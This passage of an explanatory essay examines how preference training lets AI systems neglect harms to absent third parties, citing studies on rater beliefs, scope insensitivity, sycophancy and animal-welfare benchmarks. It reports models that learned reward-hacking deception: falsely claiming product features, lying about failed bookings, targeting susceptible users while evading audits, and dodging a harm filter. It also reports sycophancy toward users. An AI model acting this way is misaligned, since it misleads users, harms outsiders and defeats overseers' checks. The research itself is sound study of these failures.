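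In practice, nobody can write down the probabilities a rater gives to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore suggest modelling her beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether a leak occurred. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all her observations vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur. The model of her beliefs need not be exact if it can represent everything the true one can. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large language models, but have not tested this. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models specified by hand do not transfer to open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model to read the agent's full record and expose deception.

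All of this assumes that the rater cares about the stranger's loss. If she gives that loss less than a tenth of its weight, she prefers plan B to plan A even when she knows about the leak. Correcting for her beliefs would then accurately show how little she cares.

### Waiting for the consequences

Another approach is to ask for feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who rates a chatbot's advice immediately is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and that the chatbot can improve the rating by making that prediction more optimistic. Their remedy, hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and the outcome, then shows the outcome to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

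They tested this mainly with chatbots that acted as shopping assistants. A customer needs some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the product details. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A large language model played the customers during training. As the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell, and one chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't.

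The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each participant rated the service, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
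| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

On the spot, people could hardly tell the two apart. The difference appeared only once they knew what they had bought.

The result is strong for users, but it doesn't extend to anyone else. Utility in this study depends only on the customer's own requirement and price, so no rating would have changed if a seller had cheated a supplier. Hindsight restricted to the user could even make things worse for the stranger whose records leaked. The firm would look back and see that the report was useful and had caused it no trouble. The rater's suspicion would then fall from 5% towards zero, and the rater would value plan B at 8 instead of 7.5.

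The simulation could include other people. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) have a language model draft an answer, act out what happens when the user follows it, and revise the answer accordingly. The model plays the user, the other people in the scene and even objects such as banks. In 875 human ratings, a fairly small model trained on the revised answers did better than GPT-4 at matching human values. However, a character hears about an action only if the model judges that the character could perceive it and needs to know. This is realistic, but it means that a person who wouldn't notice a leak in real life doesn't complain about it in the simulation either. The model also critiques each action's potential harm as the scene unfolds, which can still bring her loss to light, but this protection depends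 on the model's own grasp of what is harmful rather than on the simulated victim's response.

### Training on users' approval

In the studies above, the person giving feedback was mistaken about what had happened, but users can also reward visible harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users, some of whom approved of answers that were bad for themselves or others.

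In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about things they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs, stealing or using violence. The researchers designed some users to be gullible and keen on encouragement, and the rest to be independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background notes and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An evaluator who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen the sensible advice. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely changed. When the temptation was theft or violence, the likely victims were outside the conversation, and the training signal came entirely from a user who wanted to go ahead.

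The same study included a booking assistant in a situation close to the one Lang and colleagues analysed. Its booking tool failed, the user could not see the failure, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in conventional safety data improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

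Later work found that safety training can help, depending on the situation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues, with half of the simulated users susceptible. They measured how much more each model encouraged harm, or echoed the user's politics, with susceptible users than with others. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). Larger models exploited them more when advising them, as a general-purpose chatbot, about trying something harmful for the first time (+0.81) and when answering political questions (+0.72).

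Size alone did not explain the protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training behaved about as badly there as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues trained each model only on its own answers, and they argue that safety training helps by making harmful answers so rare that the reward rarely reinforces them. The setting also mattered, since telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation. To get close to the protective pattern of the therapy setting, the researchers also had to remove differences in writing style that revealed which users wanted validation.

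Both studies used simulated users and models far smaller than today's leading systems, so they show that such targeting can happen but not how often. They also suggest that safety training can protect absent parties only to a limited extent, because it makes some harmful answers unlikely but doesn't change the reward. A system trained to be careful around drugs and despair may still leak a stranger's records if its training didn't include such cases.

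### What more information would cure

Sometimes raters miss a harm only because nobody has checked for it. Suppose an auditor inspects a random share f of the agent's runs and tells the rater what happened, and the agent can't predict which runs those will be. If the rater's suspicion stays at 5% for uninspected runs, plan B's average score falls to 7.5 − 9.5f while plan C's rises to 7.4 + 0.5f. C overtakes B once f exceeds 1%. Raising the rater's suspicion could not put C ahead, because only an inspection can show whether a plan was careful or careless. If C were not available, the auditor would have to inspect a little over 5% of runs before A beat B. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest combining a few expensive, complete evaluations with many cheap, partial ones.

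The one-cent rounding scheme is curable in this sense because the firm's ledger records every cent. No customer will ever report the scheme, but anyone who reads the ledger will find it.

Developers find this kind of mistake most easily when they are already measuring whatever goes wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose developers trained one version too hard against their reward models. A reward model based on users' conversations gave that version a win rate of 70.7%, well above the usual range, but active users' engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers noticed and changed course because they were tracking engagement. Harm to someone who never used the chatbot would not have changed either number.

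Other harms can't be identified in individual cases, even later. An agent sorting job applications might mark one candidate down for a bad reason, and she would get the same polite rejection as everyone else. The log may record the low mark, but her loss depends on whether she would otherwise have got the job, which nobody will ever observe. A study of thousands of applications might uncover a pattern of unfair marking without revealing which applicants lost a job because of it. Hindsight doesn't help either, because nothing in her later life shows her whether the agent treated her fairly. Theories of welfare disagree about whether such a loss is bad for her at all if she never finds out.

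When raters will never see the harm, their feedback has to be about the act itself. They can judge whether it is acceptable to mark someone down because of their postcode without knowing what happened to that person. But somebody must still discover that the agent did it, and the reason for a low mark may exist only inside the agent. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the system about what it has done. They acknowledge that this depends on solving an open problem: how to get a model to report the information it has when a false answer would get a better score.

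## How well do people judge harm spread over many strangers?

Even a rater who sees the whole rounding scheme, including the ledger, and wishes the customers well must still judge how bad it is to take a cent from each of a million people. Impartial raters can speak for outsiders only if they get this roughly right. Economists and psychologists have both measured how well people make such judgments. The economists started because courts and governments needed to put a monetary value on losses that have no market price.

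### Asking people what a loss is worth

When an oil spill kills fish, the fishing fleet's accounts show the damage. The spill may also distress people who live thousands of miles away and never meant to visit, but no accounts record their loss. Economists call what these people lose passive use value, the value a person gets from knowing that a place or species exists. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) explains that people's behaviour doesn't reveal this value, so only stated preferences can measure it. The usual method is contingent valuation, a survey that describes a loss and a way of preventing it, then asks what people would pay.

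The best-known example followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The State of Alaska paid Carson and colleagues to find out what the spill had cost the American public. Interviewers questioned 1,043 people at home, with a response rate of 75.2%. They spent nearly half of each 40-minute interview explaining the damage and a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the area for ten years. Each respondent then voted for or against the plan, which came with a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120.

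Carson and colleagues used these votes and a follow-up question at a second price to estimate that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplied by the number of English-speaking households in the country, that came to $2.8 billion. They chose the median to be cautious. A lower bound on the mean, $53.60, would have given $4.87 billion, and a less cautious estimate of the mean would have given $7.19 billion. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on cleanup and restoration. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) cites an estimate of only $4 million for the recreation days lost in the area, so nearly all of the measured loss was a diffuse harm to people who were never going to be there.

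*Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes a study that used the same approach to value the damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, when a BP well leaked about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Interviewers asked 3,656 adults, with a response rate of 48%, to vote on a programme that would prevent a similar spill in return for a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. Some respondents were told about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The rest were told about all of these plus harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles. At every tax level, support for the programme was higher among those given the longer list. A cautious estimate of the average household's willingness to pay was $136 for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. The researchers multiplied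 the second figure by 112.6 million households to reach the total of $17.2 billion.

### From 2,000 birds to 200,000

Exxon paid for research of its own. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta about migrating waterfowl that land in ponds of waste oil and die. Wire-net covers would save the birds, and people would pay for the covers through higher prices. In a third of the questionnaires the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, in a third 20,000 and in a third 200,000. The only other difference in the damage was the share of the bird population it represented.

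| Deaths prevented each year | Average willingness to pay | Median | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

This is called scope insensitivity, meaning that the size of a loss makes little or no difference to what people say it is worth. Individual answers ranged from $0 to $1,550, so the study could easily have missed an increase of a third, but it would have detected one anywhere near proportional to the number of birds.

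In a second experiment, with 1,607 people, Desvousges and colleagues compared a programme for small oil spills only with one for spills of every size. People asked to name their own figure offered slightly more for the small-spill programme. The form of the question mattered much more than the size of the spills. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered $1,000 or more.

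### Thirty years of argument

To decide whether damage claims could use such surveys, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) consulted six experts under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found the bird result striking. They wrote that a person might reasonably pay less for the second 2,000 birds than for the first, but that it was hard to see how a consistent set of choices could value 198,000 further birds at zero. As a possible explanation, they reported that respondents may have taken both 2,000 and 200,000 birds to mean "hardly any", because the questionnaires described them as much less than 1% and about 2% of the population.

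The panel concluded that a good survey could be the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages, but set strict conditions. It said researchers should interview people in person or by telephone, ask them to vote on a tax instead of naming a sum themselves, describe the programme accurately and remind them forcefully of other places that remain unharmed. When it was unclear which method to use, researchers should choose the one that gives the lower figure. They also had to prove that their survey was reliable, and it would fail if people's answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage.

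Critics thought this too generous. The year after the panel reported, Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, called for a stricter test, in which the values of the parts must add up to the value of the whole. If a household would pay $20 to clean one lake and then another $15 to clean a second, it should be willing to pay $35 to clean both. They knew of no survey that had passed. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method hopeless. He argued that people overstate what they would pay, that they demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it, and that the problem of scope was probably the hardest to solve. In his view, respondents often have no settled preference and make up an answer during the survey. Hausman would give the surveys no weight in public decisions until researchers fix these faults.

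Carson, who defends the surveys, points out that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out a loss has valued it at zero. He adds that the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up also appears in real markets, so it can hardly show that surveys are defective. On scope, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review from the defenders' side, denies that insensitivity is typical and traces much of the criticism to research that Exxon sponsored. (Alaska, which was suing Exxon, sponsored the best-known study on the defenders' side.) Whitehead (2013) likewise holds that studies tend to pass scope tests, and that failing the adding-up test doesn't settle the matter. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a published reply to Hausman, claims only that the debate is still open and that dismissing the method is unwarranted. The debate has continued since then. Desvousges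 and two colleagues ran an adding-up test in 2015, and the data failed it. Whitehead questioned the quality of the data, and they replied with a list of 12 mistakes in his comment.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as passing a scope test. A survey passes if people say they would pay detectably more to prevent more damage, by any amount. The Deepwater Horizon survey passed because the amount rose by $17, or 12.5%, when dolphins, corals, snails, fish and turtles were added to the list of damage. Nobody can say what the right increase would have been, since economists are measuring how much the loss matters to the respondent, and her distress over dead birds may well level off after the first few thousand.

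That defence works for economists but not for a rater who is supposed to speak for the victims. The 200,000th bird loses as much as the first, and so does the millionth customer whose balance the firm rounds down. An answer can therefore report the respondent's own feelings accurately and still be a very poor estimate of the harm to everyone else.

### Whose losses go into the total?

Each of these totals is an average multiplied by a number of people, which somebody has to choose. Arrow and colleagues listed this choice among the method's difficulties, as "extent of the market". The policy analysts Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae raised the general problem in 1986 and called it standing, after the legal term for the right to bring a case. In cost-benefit analysis, a person has standing if the analyst counts her gains and losses.

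The Deepwater Horizon total counted only households with at least one English-speaking adult in the 48 contiguous states. Mexico and Cuba also lie on the Gulf, but the total left out anything their households would have paid. That is defensible for a claim by American trustees under American law, but in other cases the choice of whom to count can decide the result. In 2003 the White House budget office told federal agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that federal estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level after the government stopped counting damage to the rest of the world.

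Future people usually have standing, but their costs and benefits count for less because analysts discount them. The same 2003 guidance used rates of 3% and 7% a year. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as $52 today at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. One good reason to discount money is that a smaller sum invested now could grow to cover the later loss, but that helps the later victims only if somebody makes the investment and passes it on. Future people can't answer a survey either, so any value they would place on an unspoiled coast is counted only through an analyst's forecast or the goodwill of people alive now.

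These studies don't count harm to animals in its own right. The Exxon Valdez interviewers told people that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but the study counted those deaths only as far as people would pay to prevent another such spill. People's concerns also didn't quite match the harm to the birds. In early discussion groups they wanted to know whether any species might die out, so Carson and colleagues made sure the final questionnaire told them none would. Someone who cares about the survival of a species has no reason to pay a hundred times more to save a hundred times as many birds if the species is safe either way.

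Even people with full standing do not count equally. Richer respondents were willing to pay more to protect the Alaskan coast, and people with little money can't offer much however strongly they feel. For harm already done, Arrow and colleagues thought the correct question was how much compensation each person would accept, which wealth doesn't limit in the same way. But they advised against asking it because they expected unrealistically high answers.

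A developer training a model makes the same decisions less formally. If an outsider matters only because a rater cares what happens to her, she is being treated as the birds were.

### When more victims make a crime seem less serious

The psychologists' results look worse than the economists'. Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* describes three studies by the psychologist Loran Nordgren and the legal scholar Mary-Hunter McDonnell. In the first, 60 people read about a financial adviser who had defrauded either 3 clients or 30, according to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*. Those who read about 3 victims thought the crime more serious and recommended a longer prison sentence. They also came up with about three more traits when asked to imagine one of the victims. Nordgren and McDonnell think people judge a crime by how strongly they feel about it,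 and feel more for a few people they can picture than for a crowd.

In the second study, a company sold tainted food that made people ill. Participants again judged the company less harshly when it had more victims, and said they would be less inclined to report it if they worked there. Some participants also saw a photograph of one victim, with her name and occupation. This led them to recommend heavier punishment, and they were no longer more lenient when there were more victims. As Cognition and Culture notes, however, they recommended the same punishment however many people had fallen ill, although more victims should have led to heavier punishment.

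For their third study, Nordgren and McDonnell collected American court cases from 2000 to 2009 (133 of them, according to the Kellogg School of Management) in which a defendant had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Juries awarded lower damages when more people had been exposed. The juries were awarding real money, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as a laboratory effect. But the number of victims was not randomly assigned, and cases with many claimants may differ in other ways. For example, each claimant may have been less badly hurt. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than an experiment would be about how the number itself affects a jury.

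The experiments are also limited by their small sample of sixty people. Brent Strickland, commenting on the article in Cognition and Culture, pointed out that both experiments compared a number small enough to grasp at a glance (2 or 3) with one that people can only estimate (20 or 30). On his account, 10 victims and 30 might feel much the same, and the reversal would appear only when one number can be grasped at a glance and the other can't. If so, the studies provide little evidence about how people compare harm to a thousand customers with harm to a million.

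*Is a ‘Bad Individual’ more Condemnable than Several ‘Bad Individuals’?* (Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi, 2020) collected 779 responses in France to stories of fraud and tax evasion with 1, 2 or 30 offenders, and found no clear effect of the number of offenders. This doesn't directly contradict Nordgren and McDonnell, who varied the number of victims. About half of the participants also chose the highest severity rating, which left little room for any difference to appear. People recommended similar punishments for frauds of different sizes, a finding that is relevant to how they judge harm to victims.

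An older and more famous finding, the identifiable-victim effect, supports the reversal. People give more to help one named person than to help a large group they know only as a statistic. In the standard demonstration, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and invited them to give some of the money to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as those who read figures about millions of hungry people.

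Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the main parts of that work in 2023 with a much larger sample and found no such difference. They also reanalysed earlier studies and found signs that journals had mostly published positive results. The donations in their study were hypothetical, so the effect may still exist when people give away their own money. However, participants barely responded to numbers, offering about as much for one child as for millions, and Maier and colleagues suggest treating the phenomenon as a form of scope insensitivity.

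Studies of shoppers in Atlanta, online donors and French survey panels provide good evidence that concern grows far too slowly as the number of victims rises. The evidence that concern falls is much weaker. A developer should expect concern to grow too slowly, but would be unwise to rely on it falling.

All of these experiments showed each person a single version of the story, whereas a rater usually sees two outputs side by side, which should help. Arrow and colleagues noted that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand, and proposed asking people to compare a new spill with a few standard ones. But comparison also introduces errors. *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, by Geiser, Silver and Small, reports four experiments with 2,931 people, who readily condemned the worse of two acts more but were reluctant to condemn the lesser one less, as if that meant excusing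 it. People who judged an attack on two victims and then an attack on one recommended more similar sentences for the two than people who judged them in the opposite order. When both acts appeared together, participants called them equal more often when asked which deserved less punishment than when asked which deserved more. Asking raters which of two bad answers is less harmful may therefore hide differences that they would report if asked which is more harmful.

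### Which errors would more raters cancel?

Some of these errors are random, at least from the point of view of the people affected. In the bird study, one person offered nothing and another offered $1,550 for the same programme. If raters disagree this much but their errors fall evenly on both sides of the right answer, a developer can hire more raters and average their answers. Order effects are nearly as easy to fix, because the developer can shuffle the order of the outputs.

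Other errors bias every rater in the same direction, and one of them favors the victims. People tend to promise more than they pay, and a rater, who pays nothing, may be generous on a stranger's behalf. But if her generosity doesn't grow with the number of strangers, she may give too much weight to a loss that falls on ten people and far too little to one that falls on a million.

Insensitivity to numbers favours whichever interest is held by few people. To see how much, suppose the harm a rater feels from the rounding scheme is 0.001 × nᵏ, where n is the number of customers and k measures how quickly her concern grows with n. She counts every customer in full if k is 1 and ignores the number of customers if k is 0. The firm's gain is 1, as before, and she knows that there are a million customers.

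| k | The million customers weigh as much as | Value of the scheme to the rater | Probability of preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.3 customers | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 63 customers | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 customers | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 3,981 customers | −2.98 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 customers | −999 | effectively 0 |

The average answers in the bird study rose by 10% while the number of birds rose a hundredfold, which corresponds to a k of about 0.02. People may not treat customers exactly as they treat ducks, but the table shows that a rater could have a much higher k and still give the wrong answer. She turns against the scheme only if her concern grows faster than the square root of the number of people affected. If most raters had a k of 0.3, just over 30% of raters would have to count the customers in full before the pool as a whole preferred to leave the balances alone.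 Hiring ten times as many raters of the same kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in the 72%, without changing the figure.

A rater who thinks taking other people's money is simply wrong avoids this problem, because she doesn't need to multiply anything. She would mark the scheme down by the same amount whether it took money from a hundred accounts or a million, so her answers could teach a reward model to avoid skimming but not to prefer the smaller of two schemes.

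The concentrated interest can also be an individual's rather than a firm's. Suppose the assistant proposes a change that would save each of a million customers a dollar a year but eliminate one clerk's job. A rater who can picture the clerk, and to whom a million dollars spread that thinly feels like a few dollars, will reject the change even if the customers' gain could compensate the clerk many times over.

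## How do trained AI systems treat people outside the conversation?

If raters overlook some harms to outsiders and underrate others, models trained on their choices should tend to favour the user over everybody else. Researchers have tested finished models and found that many do favour the user, but preference training may not be the cause. The tendency could also come from the enormous body of human writing a model learns from before raters see its answers, or from instructions added by the company that deploys it. To trace the tendency to preference training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it is trained on people's choices.

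### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much. When a user asks about a quarrel, sycophancy may harm the other person in it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or meant to do.

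- The first set held 3,027 requests for everyday advice. Human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- The second held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster every time. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- The third held 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed 47%.

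Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49.

For the advice requests and the problematic actions, the rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly disapproved. The typical model gave about 1,400 such replies to the 6,560 problematic statements, so it openly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements. A model choosing sides at random would have sided with half of the Reddit posters, so the 51% figure shows that models often side with people whom others blame, but it does not show on its own that they favour whoever is asking. The comparison with human answers to everyday requests is better evidence that they do.

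Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a Reddit dilemma where the community had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a flattering or a critical model. The table shows the effect of flattery compared with criticism.

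| | Imagined dilemma, replies warm or neutral in tone (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, replies credited to a person or an AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

These effects held regardless of the reply's tone or supposed author. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Yet participants rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

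Preference training uses ratings like these, which are higher for responses that are worse for the absent person. For example, a user enjoys being told he was right, and his wife doesn't get an apology. Her loss is easy to see and falls on one person, since the whole conversation is about what he did to her. The ratings leave it out because only he gives them, and the model's only information about her comes from him.

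The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. This makes little difference to the wife, because participants still give the higher rating to the reply that makes an apology less likely.

Cheng and colleagues infer that training on such ratings has probably already made models more flattering, but they didn't test this by training a model. Their participants judged advice about themselves, or imagined that it was about them, whereas a paid rater comparing replies to a stranger's quarrel has no pride at stake. The paid rater is in much the same position as the Reddit community, which blamed these posters. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against training on users' own ratings than against training on paid raters' judgments.

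### Whom would a model rather help?

A model can also avoid displeasing people by steering clear of certain questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models pairs of questions and had each model pick one from each pair and answer it. They call the choices revealed preferences because the model has to do the task it picks. They used the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use to estimate how much each feature of a question makes a model more or less likely to pick it.

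All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. By the pooled estimate, the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. They would choose it over a question whose answer had a high risk of causing harm only about 67% of the time. This gap may not mean that the models avoid upsetting the asker more strongly than they avoid hurting someone. The risk of harm included harm to the asker, and Wang and colleagues had taken most of the questions from a pool already cleared of harmful ones, which may have weakened the effect of harm on the models' choices.

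Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (October 2026) used this method in *Social Priors* to measure how much a model prefers helping its user over helping someone else. They took 60 tasks, half creative and half tedious, and described each in several ways that differed only in who would benefit: a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. They then had Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, choose between two different tasks at a time.

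Helping the user scored 1.57 units above helping a third party. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model would choose the user's task about 83% of the time, other things being equal. Helping the user scored 2.94 units above a task that benefits nobody, which puts helping a third party 1.37 units above that task. The model would therefore choose the third party's task over the one that benefits nobody about 80% of the time.

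This is a preference about whom to help when no one stands to lose. It doesn't show what the model would do if helping the user meant taking something from the third party, as in the rounding scheme. An assistant is also supposed to serve its user, so its developers wanted some preference of this kind.

Kumar and colleagues did not test what caused the gap of 1.57, but they shrank it without using preference data. They trained copies of the model on invented news articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. One version of these documents described most users as trying to exploit others. The copy trained on that version preferred helping the user to helping a third party by only 0.15 units, or about 54% of the time. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B.

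The retrained copy was less devoted to its user than the original model, but it was no kinder to other people. Helping a third party also became less attractive to it, though the drop was smaller than for helping the user. Its average response to openly malicious requests rose from 0.03 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 for refusing to 1 for helping directly. Kumar and colleagues also ran a simulated fishery with 15 groups, each made up of one retrained copy and four unaltered agents. Unaltered agents could otherwise keep the lake stocked for the full 12 months, but none of these groups lasted that long.

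A model's attitude to users and strangers can therefore change because of what it reads, so a gap between the two attitudes in a finished model is weak evidence about what its raters preferred. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found. For example, models prefer short tedious tasks to long ones, although training often rewards them for doing tedious work.

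### Animals in the way

Better recruitment could bring more kinds of people into the pool of raters, but it could not bring in animals. Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that efforts to make AI follow human intentions, preferences or values largely disregard animals, and that the resulting systems put animals at serious risk. They argue that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice, so developers have strong reasons to give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare.

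*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing that standard. Nine language models each directed two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no fuel, or go round it. The detour usually took 2 units of fuel from a supply of around 200, and sometimes took none. No tractor ever ran out of fuel.

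According to the models' instructions, their score depended on crops delivered, teamwork and "your morality", which was left undefined. Even so, the share of encountered animals that the models killed ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. Every model almost always steered round rocks, which dented the tractor and used up 10 units of fuel when hit, so incompetence can't explain the deaths. Sparing animals didn't interfere with the work either, as GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals in total and brought in the best harvest.

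Five of six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals when the instructions mentioned morality, but all six killed more than 84% when the researchers removed that mention. When the researchers added a few lines about how the tractor works after the moral instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39% of the animals instead of 4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 killed 18% instead of 3%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect.

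All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than showing compassion. If that is right, the models spared the chickens more often than the opossums because the chickens belonged to the user.

A travel-booking test by an overlapping team gave similar results. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Each of 13 scenarios offered at least one outing that exploits animals, such as a bullfight or a camel ride, and at least one that doesn't. Picking at random would have avoided the exploitative outings 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the two worst did so 19% of the time.

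Random choice is a poor baseline here, as the researchers acknowledge, because they wrote the exploitative outing to be the closest match to the customer's request. If someone asks for an authentic Sevillian spectacle, an agent that does its job well will find the bullfight. A low score may therefore reflect indifference to animals, attention to the customer, or both. This makes the score a poor measure of callousness, but the test is realistic because the option a user wants is often one that harms an outsider.

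When the instructions described the agent's employer as favouring outings that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. As on the farm, most models could take animals into account but needed a prompt to do so. An operator who cares about animals can supply that prompt, but the payments firm has no particular reason to remind its assistant about the customers.

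Without a prompt, the results varied widely between outings. The models avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when it was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but 1% of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. They avoided it more often when the activity's cruelty gets more attention in web searches, news articles and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). The sample is small and the researchers did not observe the training data, but this is what one would expect if models learn about an animal's interests only from people who have noticed and complained.

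Models also follow human custom when they write about animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that models often rationalised harm to pigs, cows and chickens but almost always refused to do so for cats, dogs or dolphins. Yet most of the models scored slightly better than the average person on a standard questionnaire about prejudice against animals. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing tests ask a single question and make the moral issue explicit, whereas in everyday use animal welfare tends to come up implicitly. The tractor and travel tests are more informative here because they don't ask the model what it thinks of animals.

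None of this research isolates the effect of raters' preferences. Human writing is full of the same distinctions between pets and livestock, so a model could have learned them before any rater saw its answers. Later training can also have an effect. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that safety training made three small models attribute less of a mind to animals than people do, but this finding concerns safety training in general, not preference data.

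A model's stated opinions can also be a poor guide to how it treats people. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on accounts of exploitative users, and these copies expressed less trust in people on a questionnaire than copies trained on other accounts. But the distrustful copies sent more money than the original model did in a game where the researchers tripled whatever a model sent to a stranger, who could then return some of it. They sent almost nothing only after seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The mismatch did not recur in OLMo-3.1-32B, where copies with the same training sent a stranger less than the original did.

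### When helping one person boxes in another

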